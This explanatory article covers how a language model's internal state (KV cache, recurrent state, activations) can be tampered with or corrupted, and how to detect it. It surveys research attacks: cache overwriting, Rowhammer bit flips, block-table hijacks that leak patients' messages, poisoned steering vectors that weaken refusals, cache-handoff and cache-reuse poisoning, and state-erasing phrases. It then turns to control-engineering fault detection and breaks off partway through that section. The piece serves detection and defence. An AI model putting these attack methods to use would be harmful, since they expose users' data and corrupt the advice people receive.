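# Detecting tampered or corrupted internal state in deployed language models

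## What is a language model's internal state, and when has it been tampered with?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Chatbots and AI agents run on language models. The model calculates these probabilities from the text and its weights, which are the millions or billions of numbers fixed during training. Its internal state is the working data it produces during this calculation, which can last from a fraction of a second to a day.

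The weights and the text normally determine a language model's internal state completely, apart from rounding. But the state is stored in ordinary computer memory, and anything that can write to that memory can change it, including an intruder, the company running the model, a bug, or a failing chip. The prompt stays unchanged, so someone reading the conversation may see nothing wrong. Detecting such a change requires knowing what the state consists of and what it should have been.

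### From a prompt to the next word

Our example is GPT-2 small processing the prompt "The capital of France is". This 2019 model is tiny by present standards but has the same basic design, the transformer, as most of its successors. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…* (Pakniyat, 2026) writes out every operation of such a model as an equation, with GPT-2 small as the running example.

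The program first splits the text into tokens, which are fragments from its vocabulary of 50,257. This text has five tokens, one per word. For each token, the program looks up a vector (a list of 768 numbers) in a learned table and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

The five vectors then pass through 12 layers. Each layer makes two calculations and adds both results to what was there before:

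h ← h + attention(h), then h ← h + MLP(h)

The running total h at each token position is called the residual stream. Attention moves information between positions. The layer computes three shorter vectors from each position's vector: a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "is", it multiplies the query there with the key of every token so far, turns the five scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the five values in those proportions. If "France" scores high, its value makes up most of the mixture. Each layer of GPT-2 small does this in 12 parallel heads, each with its own queries, keys and values of 64 numbers. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. All these intermediate numbers are called activations.

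After the last layer, the program uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for each vocabulary entry, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token. It adds this token, say "Paris", to the text, which now has six tokens, and the cycle starts again.

A token's attention reaches only itself and earlier tokens, so adding "Paris" doesn't change any of the numbers at the first five positions. The program therefore stores the keys and values in the KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. The first pass over the prompt (prompt processing) fills the cache, and every later step reads all of it and adds one entry per layer. For GPT-2 small, one token's entries across all layers total 2 × 12 × 12 × 64 = 18,432 numbers. For a model built like Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the same calculation gives 320 KiB per token and about 40 GiB for a text of 128,000 tokens,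 according to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026).

Pakniyat proves that the cache is a complete internal state in the control engineer's sense. The cache and the newest token together determine the next cache and the next set of probabilities. From the second step on, the program uses the cache in place of the earlier text, which is why a change to the cache matters so much.

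A fresh run over the text would reproduce everything in the model's key-value cache. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the cache from six models of up to 4 billion parameters and recomputed everything at each step. Every model generated the same 30 tokens as it had with the cache. Keys and values are fixed projections of the residual stream. In Google's Gemma 3-4B, a token's keys and values take up 136 KB, while a residual-stream vector takes up 5 KB.

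### How long each part lasts

Most activations last only until the next layer has used them, but the cache lasts at least until the reply ends, and often much longer. Li and colleagues distinguish between caches that serve one request, one user's session, and many sessions or users.

Sharing the cache between users saves computation because many requests open with the same text, such as a long set of standing instructions. In vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, the server cuts the cache into blocks and labels each block with a hash, a short fingerprint. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the server computes the hash from the tokens in the block, the hash of the previous block, and extras such as the identity of an attached image. A new request with the same opening tokens produces the same hashes, so the server reuses the stored blocks. To keep groups of users apart,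 an operator can add a "salt" to the hash, a string that only one group shares. The server doesn't use the stored keys and values to compute the hash, so the hash still matches if they change.

Commercial services work similarly. OpenAI stores the keys and values of a reusable opening, not the tokens themselves. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, its caches last at least five minutes, or an hour at extra cost, and are not shared between organisations. On Azure, according to Microsoft's *prompt caching* page, caches usually disappear after five to ten idle minutes, but an extended option moves them to storage attached to the GPU (the processor that runs the model) and keeps them for up to 24 hours. An altered block can therefore outlast the conversation in which it changed and enter later ones that begin with the same words, at least within the same organisation.

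Some models do not keep an entry for every token. Recurrent layers, of which state-space layers such as Mamba-2 are the best-known kind, squeeze the whole past into a block of numbers of constant size. *Priming* (2026) calls the KV cache an eidetic memory and the recurrent state a fading one. The update, as *LinearKV* (2026) writes it, is

S_i = T_i S_{i−1} + u_i

where S is the state, u_i the contribution of the new token, and T_i a factor that shrinks the old state and in some designs also erases part of it. The saving is large. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters and 128,000 tokens, *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) gives 25.77 GB for an ordinary KV cache and 26 MB for 24 Mamba-2 layers. Many recent open models are hybrids. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B has 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers.

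*Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (Shin, 2026) points out that the two kinds of memory carry errors differently. A wrong key stays wrong, in one place, for as long as the cache exists, while an error in a recurrent state passes into every later state and gradually fades. If the layer multiplies its old state by 0.99 at each token, half the error is gone after 69 tokens (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99), but by then it may already have changed the words the model wrote. The intermediate states can't be checked afterward, because the server needs only the final state after processing the prompt and doesn't keep the others.

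### The state that should have occurred

For both kinds of model the honest state after t tokens is

s_t = F(W, x_1, …, x_t)

Here W stands for the intended weights, x_1 to x_t for the recorded tokens, including those the model generated, and F for the intended computation. The formula holds even though the program samples tokens at random, because each token becomes an ordinary input once it is recorded.

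An observed state can differ from s_t without having been altered, because Pakniyat's proof assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions affects the result. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The order can change with the number of rows a GPU processes together. In the same post, a GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication a thousand times gives the same answer to the last bit, but the answer for a single row changes when the GPU processes it with 2,047 others. Servers group requests into batches, so the model's internal state for a user's request depends slightly on how busy the server is. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes how successive generations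 of NVIDIA chips also round differently inside their matrix units, in ways the official documentation leaves out.

Small numerical differences can change a model's output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same prompts under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always choosing the most probable token. At one point in an answer, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point in another, so the two runs chose different words. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in the common 16-bit format bfloat16, and did not vary with 32-bit numbers. These differences don't count as tampering, because each run has its own recorded text and s_t is the state that belongs to that text.

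The definition needs a tolerance. Let ŝ_t be the observed state and ε the largest distance from s_t that runs without tampering or faults produce on the machines in use. The state has been altered if ŝ_t is further than ε from s_t. It has been tampered with if someone altered it deliberately, and corrupted if the change was accidental.

A change smaller than ε passes as honest whoever made it, and a noisy server leaves more room for such changes than a reproducible one. F also has to include any shortcuts the operator has chosen. For example, many servers save memory by storing the cache in 4 bits per number. Shin found that this raises the prediction loss of Qwen3.5 models by at most 0.03 nats (a logarithmic unit), whereas storing the recurrent state in 4 bits raises it by about one nat, which is a serious drop in quality. Even the second choice is not corruption in the present sense if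 the operator intended it, because the rounding is then part of F.

### Five test cases

An intruder could tamper with a model's internal state by adding a steering vector, which is a direction in activation space that corresponds to some concept or behaviour. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) built one for "all caps" by recording a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracting its activations on a control prompt. Adding this vector to the residual stream at some layer pushes the model towards the concept. The procedure is called concept injection when an experimenter uses a known concept to test whether the model's answers register it.

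If an intruder adds such a vector to a deployed model, the model's state differs from s_t, so it has been tampered with. The layers above compute their keys and values from the altered stream, and the cache stores them. The exact relation that Qasim and colleagues found between stream and cache still holds in those layers, so the state can be internally consistent even though the text would not have produced it. Only a comparison with the state computed from the tokens reveals the discrepancy.

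Suppose the company running the model openly adds the same vector because it wants a more cautious assistant. The arithmetic and the resulting state ŝ_t are identical to those in the unauthorised case. Both states are altered relative to the plain formula, and inspecting the numbers can't distinguish them. Determining whether the change was authorised requires a record, kept outside the model, of who had permission to do what. If the operator records the vector, the layer and the strength, the steering can become part of F, and a state without it would then be suspicious.

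**A flipped bit in the cache.** Memory errors sometimes turn a stored 0 into a 1. When this happens in the cache, a key or value changes but the prompt and weights stay intact. An accidental change like this is corruption, though its size depends on which bit flips. In bfloat16, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, a change that may well fall within ε, while flipping the highest exponent bit gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (Hossain, Saha et al., 2025) defines a deliberate attack of the same kind, in which an adversary adds a disturbance to cached keys without touching the prompt or weights.

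An attacker can hide a malicious prompt in a web page, and an AI agent that reads the page may then follow it. The outcome may be very harmful, but the model's state is still exactly what the weights compute from those tokens, so checking the state against the input finds nothing. The same is true of inserted text, which is text that someone places in the model's own turn, as long as the record contains it.

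A backdoor in the weights is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained the model to produce when it sees a certain trigger phrase. The model's internal state still follows from the tokens and the weights in use, so a check against those weights finds nothing wrong. If an intruder replaced the weights on the server and the developer still has the originals, the originals serve as the reference, and a comparison with them can reveal the change. But if the backdoor was added during training, the developer's master copy contains it too, so there are no clean weights to compare with.

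### Measuring a detector

Because of the tolerance, a detector usually gives each state a score, higher for more suspicious states, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose four altered states score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and five unaltered ones score 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0. With the threshold at 5.5, the detector flags three of the four altered states and none of the unaltered ones, a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 0%. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 catches all four altered states but also flags two of the five unaltered ones, a false-alarm rate of 40%.

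Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It equals the probability that a random altered state scores higher than a random unaltered one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one altered and one unaltered state. The altered states scoring 9, 7 and 6 each outscore all five unaltered ones, and the one scoring 3 outscores three of them, so the AUROC is 18/20 = 0.90. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

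A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless if alterations are rare. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, ten of them altered, and its detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detector will catch about ten altered conversations and flag about 10,000 unaltered ones, so about one alarm in a thousand is real. To cut false alarms to ten a day, the operator would have to raise the threshold until the false-alarm rate is one in 100,000. The detection rate at that threshold is what matters, and the AUROC does not give it.

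## How does internal state get altered, and what harm follows?

Most of what researchers know about altered internal state comes from experiments on models they run themselves. They change the state, keep the prompt the same and record the effect on the output. Whether an outsider could make the same change to a commercial service depends on their access, which ranges from write permission on the server's memory to an ordinary chat account.

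### Writing to the cache

An intruder or insider who can write to the server's memory can replace part of the key-value cache while the model is answering. Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, call this history swapping. They asked four of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, for a technical explanation of espresso extraction. Partway through the answer, they overwrote the most recent part of the cache with keys and values from a separate run about the life cycle of a star. The prompt and the text already displayed stayed the same.

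The experiment covered 324 combinations of model, answer length, timing, share of the cache and choice of layers. The topic changed in 64 of them, or about 20%. All 64 involved overwriting every layer, and overwriting a quarter of the layers never changed the topic. The settings imply that 108 runs overwrote every layer, so the topic changed in about 59% of those.

The results were erratic. In one series with the 8-billion-parameter model, swapping 25% of the cache left the answer on topic for about 800 tokens before it switched to stars. Swapping 50% made the model repeat "1000" until it ran out of space. Swapping 75% changed the topic at once, but the answer included a table of espresso variables near the end, probably because the untouched part of the cache still held the original request. A user would notice all of these. Smaller changes had subtler effects. In one run where the swap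 affected only the later layers, the answer stayed on coffee, but a numbered list reached item 8 and then went back to 6. The experiment used only one pair of very different topics, so it doesn't show how visible a swap between similar topics would be.

Hossain and colleagues made cruder changes, adding random noise to cached keys, setting some to zero or rotating them, usually in one middle layer of GPT-2 Medium, LLaMA-2 7B or Gemma-7B. The attention score of a cached token is q·k/√d, where q is the query, k the key and d their length. Adding a disturbance δ to the key changes the score by q·δ/√d, which is at most ‖q‖‖δ‖/√d, so a small disturbance changes the score only a little. The paper extends this bound to the model's output by folding several constants into δ, so the result shows how the effect scales but gives no practical limit.

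The damage depended on the task. On SQuAD, a test in which the model answers questions by picking words out of a passage, the F1 score (overlap with the correct words, out of 100) fell from 77.4 to 7.2. Accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell by just over 23% under strong disturbance. AI agents, tested only under mild disturbances, completed as many tasks as before.

The evidence is also uneven across models. GPT-2 Medium hardly reacted to perturbations across a range of layers and strengths, and Gemma scored 0% on one test even with a clean cache because the setup mismatched tokens and labels. A damaged cache can also make a model look more confident. Zeroing keys in LLaMA-2 lowered its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, by 43% and left its accuracy unchanged.

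### Flipping bits from another program

An attacker may not need write permission to change data in memory. Repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, even if those rows belong to another program. An attacker can use this technique, called Rowhammer, from an ordinary program on the same machine.

In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) flipped a single bit in one cached value while a model was processing a question, which made it give an answer they had chosen in advance. They tested five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on four multiple-choice and classification datasets. The flip worked at least 97% of the time for every model, dataset and target answer, and usually 100%. One bit is enough because flipping a high exponent bit makes the value so large that it outweighs everything else in the attention mixture.

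The attack leaves the prompt and weights untouched, and the altered cache is temporary, so the user sees only a wrong answer in the expected format. But every test had between four and six possible answers, and forcing the model to pick one of them is much easier than steering a paragraph of text, which the researchers didn't try.

Al Nahian and colleagues report that they also flipped the chosen bit physically on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU, which forced each of four answers every time. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) describes that hardware work more narrowly, as a separate reproduction of an existing bit-flip benchmark. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits, but it slows machine-learning work on the A6000 by 3% to 10%, and not every operator turns it on. Researchers have also bypassed it on some hardware.

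Wang, Boy and colleagues alter the table in which vLLM records which cache blocks, here of 16 tokens each, belong to which request. Changing one entry makes a request read a block that belongs to another request. The cached values themselves are unchanged, so checking the contents of the blocks would find nothing wrong, but the state that the model uses no longer follows from the user's text.

The researchers first imitated this fault in software on seven models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. When they changed the attacker's entry, the reply to a question about flu included another user's lung cancer diagnosis. All seven models leaked text in this way. When they changed the victim's entry, the model answered the victim using the attacker's text. In one example, the victim reported crushing chest pain, a numb left arm and cold sweats. The normal reply was advice to seek medical attention immediately,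 but the altered reply attributed the pain to food and stress, both mentioned in the attacker's message.

The study used 248 scenarios built from real patient messages, with five language models as judges. Between 5.2% and 41.1% of the altered replies recommended less urgent care than the original while still seeming to fit the patient's question. Part of that range comes from disagreement between the judges. For Llama-3.2-1B, one judge put the figure at 5.2% and another at 31.9%.

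The similarity of the two messages mainly affected whether a patient could notice the tampering. When the attacker asked about a different complaint, replies fitted the patient's question 11 to 19 percentage points less often, but the share of replies giving less urgent advice hardly changed. The topic jumps in the history-swapping experiment therefore make altered caches look easier to spot than they would be if the attacker chose a similar topic.

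The researchers then used real Rowhammer on a desktop computer that served a 1-billion-parameter model from ordinary memory. With up to 90 minutes per attempt, they leaked the victim's text in 3 of 10 attempts and altered the victim's reply in 8 of 10. They made the attack easier by using a kernel module to put the table on a vulnerable spot in memory and by pausing the server while they flipped bits. Without the module, the table landed on the right spot in 36 of 302 tries. They didn't attempt the complete attack on a GPU.

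### Supplying a steering vector

An operator may install the alteration unknowingly. Developers often compute steering vectors from datasets of contrasting texts, and some share these datasets. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, replaced 4% to 6% of the tokens in such datasets, mostly with near-synonyms. Their edits tilted the resulting vector against the refusal direction, a direction in activation space that strongly influences whether a model declines a request.

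The tests covered vectors for Spanish, French, lowercase and bold text on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models complied with 20% to 55% of harmful requests when given the poisoned vectors, compared with less than 11% in seven of the eight cases when given clean ones. The poisoned vectors mostly produced the advertised style about as well as the clean ones, so an operator who tried them on harmless prompts would see nothing odd. Recomputing the vector from the shared texts wouldn't reveal the tampering either, because the edited texts produce the same poisoned vector.

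Steering can also unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, added vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by as much as 57 percentage points for some traits and fell by as much as 50 for others. In Qwen2.5 14B, a vector for self-awareness raised the share from 4% to 42%. Combining that vector with a simple jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around refusals, raised it to 80%.

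The angle between the trait's vector and the refusal direction predicted the vector's effect on safety much better than the trait's meaning, which was a poor predictor. Under one type of jailbreak, the correlations between angle and effect were between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, but the smallest model showed no such relationship. When the researchers removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, its effect on safety shrank, which suggests that the overlap is a cause of the effect.

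Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, found the same problem with vectors that a developer might want to use. One vector reduced needless refusals, and another encouraged valid JSON, a structured data format. On Gemma-7B, the JSON vector raised the share of valid outputs from 69% to 81%. Both vectors made the tested models easier to jailbreak, and in some cases automated attacks succeeded nearly 99% of the time. The attackers used only the chat interface and had no control over the vector.

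Users of these models would see a normal assistant that was sometimes too willing to help. If the vector is recorded as part of F, comparing the state with s_t can't reveal the problem.

### Passing caches between agents

Some experimental systems let several AI agents cooperate by passing each other caches instead of written messages. This saves computation but leaves no messages for a person to read. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked a system with a planner, a critic, a refiner and a judge, all running on Qwen3-4B. They compared caches from runs with and without a malicious text and averaged the differences, a method called DiffMean. They then added this average, much like a steering vector, to the caches in runs where the malicious text never appeared.

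The effect depended on which handoff they altered. The system normally solved 87% of a set of school mathematics problems. Altering the cache between refiner and judge cut this to 37%, and between planner and critic to 61%. Altering it between critic and refiner raised accuracy slightly, to 88.5%, but a direction the researchers trained specifically for the attack reduced accuracy to 3% at the same handoff. These are the strongest results from a search over layers and strengths, so an attacker with one attempt should expect a smaller effect.

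*KVMARK* (2026), summarising this attack, reports that a single direction kept 92% of its effect on new problems, so the attacker doesn't need to prepare one for each input. In one version of the experiment, changing keys and values together lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points, while changing only the values moved it by less than one point. *KVMARK* treats the value-only change as nearly undetectable from output quality. But the attacker wanted to lower accuracy, so the value-only change also failed as an attack.

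More conventional systems already move caches between machines. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) cites DistServe, which splits prompt processing and generation between GPUs, and Mooncake, which builds its serving design around the cache. In both, someone could alter a cache in transit.

A cache normally works only in the model that produced it, but a small learned program called a mapper can translate it for a different model. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads). The model followed 0.4% of the hidden instructions when it read the material itself. When a 3-billion-parameter model read the material and passed on its cache, Meta-SecAlign-8B followed about 30% with four standard mappers and 44.2% with another.

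The attacker in this test only had to plant text where the smaller model would read it, and nobody altered the cache in transit. Meta-SecAlign's training taught it to encode trusted instructions and untrusted material differently, but in this test it never encoded the material. An attacker who knows the mapper can also search for jailbreak prompts by working backwards through it. When the researchers did this, they reached a 92.5% success rate on a model where the same kind of search without the mapper reached 37.5%.

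### Planting text that changes the state later

On some services, an attacker could poison a cache from the chat window. Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, studied systems that save the caches of earlier answers and reuse them for similar questions. The attacker gets the model to write misleading reasoning followed by a harmless-looking reply. The system discards the reasoning and keeps the reply with its cache. But the model computed the reply's keys and values while attending to the reasoning, so the saved cache still carries the reasoning's influence.

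The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on science questions and programming tasks. When the later question was identical to the attacker's, the model gave the planted answer in 40% to 79% of cases. Recomputing the cache from the reply alone lowered the success rate in every setting, which confirms that the discarded reasoning contributed to the attack's success. For related but different questions, the attack succeeded in 16% to 46% of cases. However, the researchers had filled the store with the attacker's entries, whereas a busy service would have many legitimate entries competing with them.

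A filter for malicious text flagged 1% of the saved replies. It read only the replies, and a filter that also read the reasoning might do better. What the server records matters here because the saved cache exactly matches the full conversation but not the text that the system kept.

In a recurrent model like Mamba, certain phrases can erase most of the internal state. Mamba multiplies its old state at each step by a factor that depends on the current token, and these phrases make the factor small. If the factor stays at 0.3, for example, less than 0.1% of the old state remains after six tokens, and the state then reflects mostly the new input.

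In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) gave models a scientific abstract, a short phrase such as a fake notice that earlier text had been deleted, and six more abstracts, then asked about the first abstract. Scores ranged from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect answers. Mamba-2.8B scored 0.24 without a phrase and an average of 0.09 with one. Its baseline was already low, but five of the seven phrases caused a statistically significant drop. SmolLM3-3B, a transformer of similar size, never scored below 0.98.

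Jamba-1.7-Mini, a 52-billion-parameter hybrid of Mamba and attention layers, still scored above 0.99 with the same phrases, but one optimised sequence reduced its score to zero. That sequence contained an end-of-text marker and also worked against Pythia-2.8B, which has no recurrent layers, so recurrent memory can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers also put similar phrases in front of prompt injections. Jamba's score for following the injected instruction rose from 0.49 to 0.74, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's fell from 0.27 to 0.17. They take this as evidence of a weakness specific to recurrent memory, but their own breakdown makes that less certain. A fake completion alone multiplied the score by about 1.46 in both models. Llama's score fell because the phrases also included an instruction to ignore earlier text, which seems to have made the model more resistant to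 the injection.

These phrases are visible in the input, and the resulting state is exactly what the weights compute from the text. Detecting this attack therefore means recognising that the state is harmful, since there is no mismatch between the state and the text to find. The same group has built such a detector, called CLASP.

### From the laboratory to production

The attacks differ widely in the access they need and in how far the researchers showed that an attacker could get it.

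| Route | What the attacker needs | How the researchers got it | Does the state match the recorded text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten or disturbed cache (Ganesh and colleagues; Hossain and colleagues) | Write access to the cache | Assumed it | No |
| Flipped bit (Al Nahian and colleagues) | A program on the same machine | Software, plus tests on one GPU type | No |
| Altered block table (Wang, Boy and colleagues) | A program on the same machine and a user account | Software, plus a hardware test with help | No |
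| Poisoned steering data (Aidakhmetov and colleagues) | An operator who adopts the data | Played the operator themselves | Yes, if the vector is on record |
| Altered handoff (Wang, Huang and colleagues) | Write access to caches in transit | Assumed it | No |
| Cache from another model (Baser and colleagues) | Text that the other model reads | Planted text in a test system | Only if the mapper counts as part of F |
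| Reused reasoning (Zhu and colleagues) | A chat account | Chat with a test system | Not if the server keeps only the reply |
| Memory-erasing phrases (Le Mercier and colleagues) | Text in the prompt | Wrote the prompt | Yes |

None of these experiments targeted a live service. BlockJack came closest, because it worked on an unmodified release of vLLM. The vLLM team confirmed the vulnerability on 22 September 2026, and the maintainer of Sonar, a related program, reproduced it in November. Both projects have since written patches that check the block table against a second record before using it.

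vLLM had already dealt with another way of giving a request the wrong blocks. In February 2025 the project published a security advisory about the hashes that it uses to recognise reusable text. A change in the programming language Python had made one ingredient of the hash predictable, so an attacker could more easily construct a prompt whose hash matched someone else's. The server would then reuse blocks that it had computed from different text. The resulting state would be altered in the sense used here, but the advisory described a weakness and not an attack on a real user. Later research, which Wang, Boy and colleagues cite, did use such collisions to make other requests read blocks that an attacker had prepared.

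Memory faults also flip bits without an attacker. A random flip usually does little harm because trained models tolerate small disturbances. *CacheTrap* worked so well because it flipped a bit the researchers had chosen. A random flip can still do harm, especially in a cache block that many requests share.

The best-known production incident was an accident. In September 2025 Anthropic published a postmortem that traced several weeks of degraded Claude responses to three bugs:

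- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for a longer context window. This could count as corruption, since those servers weren't running the intended configuration, but Anthropic didn't publish the activations that would settle it.
- A misconfiguration occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. Anthropic placed the error in token generation, which leaves open whether the activations were wrong or only the final scores.
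- A compiler bug sometimes produced wrong results when the server picked out the most probable tokens. This happened after the model had computed its state, and the badly chosen token then became part of the recorded text, so comparing the state with s_t would have found nothing.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting.

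## How do engineers detect faults by comparing prediction with measurement?

Control engineers, who design the systems that keep aircraft and power stations running as intended, face a similar problem. A machine has an internal state, such as its speed or the water level in its tanks, and a fault can change that state, or a sensor's reading of it, without any obvious sign. Since the early 1970s, engineers have detected such faults by calculating what each sensor should read and comparing the result with the actual reading, a method called model-based fault detection.

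The simplest way to check a sensor is to install two more and take a majority vote, but this requires a lot of hardware. *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization* (Beard, 1971) showed how the equations that describe a machine could replace much of this extra hardware. Beard's filter calculated an "expected" sensor output, and any difference from the actual output was evidence of a fault.

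### The model and the residual

The standard model has two equations:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

y(k) = Cx(k)

Here k counts time steps, and x is the state, a list of n numbers that determines what the machine does next. The input u holds the commands to engines or valves, and y holds the sensor readings. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B how the commands change it, and C how the readings depend on it. The engineer knows u and y but usually not x.

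The residual is the measurement minus the prediction, r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k). With a perfect model and noiseless sensors, it would be zero until a fault occurred. Real sensors are noisy, so the residual varies around zero even without a fault, and the monitor has to test whether it is far enough from zero to indicate one.

Chow (1980), in *Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, uses a moving vehicle as an example. If the vehicle keeps 90% of its speed at each step and the engine adds u, the model is

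x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k), y(k) = x(k)

A vehicle that starts at speed 10 with a constant input of 1 stays at 10, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. If its speedometer reads 10.2, the residual is 0.2.

Chow divides fault detection into two stages, generating the residual and deciding what it means. In the 1984 paper *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, Chow and Willsky argued that errors in the model should be dealt with in the first stage. For example, an aircraft's speed and acceleration are related in two ways. Acceleration is by definition the rate at which speed changes, so this relation is exact. Acceleration also depends on speed through aerodynamic forces, which engineers know only roughly from experiments. Chow recommends building the residual on the exact relation wherever possible.

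### Three ways to produce a residual

A parity relation combines readings and inputs in such a way that the unknown state cancels out. For the vehicle, two successive readings are y(k) = x(k) and y(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k). Subtracting 0.9 times the first from the second removes x(k) and leaves

r(k+1) = y(k+1) − 0.9y(k) − u(k)

The same method works for any model of this form. Without inputs, successive readings from one sensor are Cx, CAx, CA²x and so on. The engineer chooses weights that make the weighted sum of the rows C, CA, CA², … zero. Such weights always exist for n + 1 readings, because n + 1 rows of n numbers can't all be independent. The engineer then subtracts the known effect of the inputs from the readings and applies the weights, which gives a residual that doesn't depend on the state.

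An observer is a copy of the model that runs alongside the machine and uses each residual to correct its estimate x̂ of the state:

r(k) = y(k) − Cx̂(k)

x̂(k+1) = Ax̂(k) + Bu(k) + Lr(k)

The engineer chooses the gain L. Subtracting the second line from the model's first equation shows what happens to the error e = x − x̂ when nothing is broken:

e(k+1) = (A − LC)e(k)

With L = 0.4, the error in the vehicle's estimated speed halves at every step (0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5), so the engineer doesn't need to know the starting speed.

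The Kalman filter is an observer that calculates its gain from the size of the noise, so that the estimate is as accurate as possible on average. Engineers call its residual the innovation, because it is the part of a new reading that the filter couldn't predict from earlier ones. The filter also calculates how large the innovation should normally be. Its covariance is

S = CPCᵀ + R

where P is the covariance of the error in the predicted state and R that of the sensor noise. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), the quantity rᵀS⁻¹r follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are readings. This gives the engineer a principled threshold. With one reading, for instance, rᵀS⁻¹r exceeds 6.63 in only 1% of fault-free samples.

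Fioravanti, Mazzá and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables Using Distributed Deformation Sensing*, apply this test to undersea cables that measure their own strain. They average the innovation over the last M samples and use T = M r̄ᵀS⁻¹r̄, where r̄ is the average. A steady push on the cable adds to T in proportion to M, while the noise contributes the same amount whatever M is. They tested the method only in simulation and warn that waves and currents may not behave like independent Gaussian noise. In that case, the engineer should set the threshold from recordings of normal operation.

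A fault detector's false-alarm rate can be far from the calculated one. *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System* (Bueno, Chow and colleagues, 1975) describes a detector tested on a simulated F-8 aircraft. It checked a Kalman filter's recent residuals for the pattern that each type of failure was calculated to leave. At the lowest threshold, the formula gave a false-alarm probability of 8.2%, but in fault-free simulations some alarm was active in 48% to 76% of time steps, depending on the type of failure. Counting repeated alarms about the same supposed failure only once reduced this to between 10% and 15%. These simulation results are averages over just two runs. The formula covers a single test, whereas the detector ran one for every recent moment at which a failure might have started.

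Raising the threshold reduced false alarms but delayed detection. For a lasting pitch-rate sensor error of one standard deviation, raising the threshold from 7 to 14 lengthened the delay from 2 to 7 time steps in one run and from 5 to 9 in the other.

### Catching a small bias

Suppose the vehicle's speedometer has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and then develops a constant bias of 0.15. The monitor has the starting speed and every input, so it can predict the speed by running the model forward without using the speedometer. Its residual is only noise before the fault and noise plus 0.15 afterwards.

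The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single residual is larger than 0.3 in either direction. That is three standard deviations, so false alarms occur about once in 370 samples. After the fault, the residual passes 0.3 only if the noise adds more than 0.15, which has a probability of 6.7%. The rule therefore takes 15 samples on average to catch the bias.

A cumulative sum, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence from many samples:

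S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + r(k) − 0.075)

In this formula S is the running sum, not the covariance above. The monitor raises an alarm when it exceeds 0.5. The allowance of 0.075 is half the bias that the engineer wants to catch. Without a fault, each sample lowers the sum by 0.075 on average, and it keeps returning to zero. With the bias, each sample raises it by 0.075 on average, so it reaches 0.5 after about seven samples. Here is one possible sequence after the fault:

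| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.045 | 0.210 | 0.185 | 0.300 | 0.365 | 0.370 | 0.555 |

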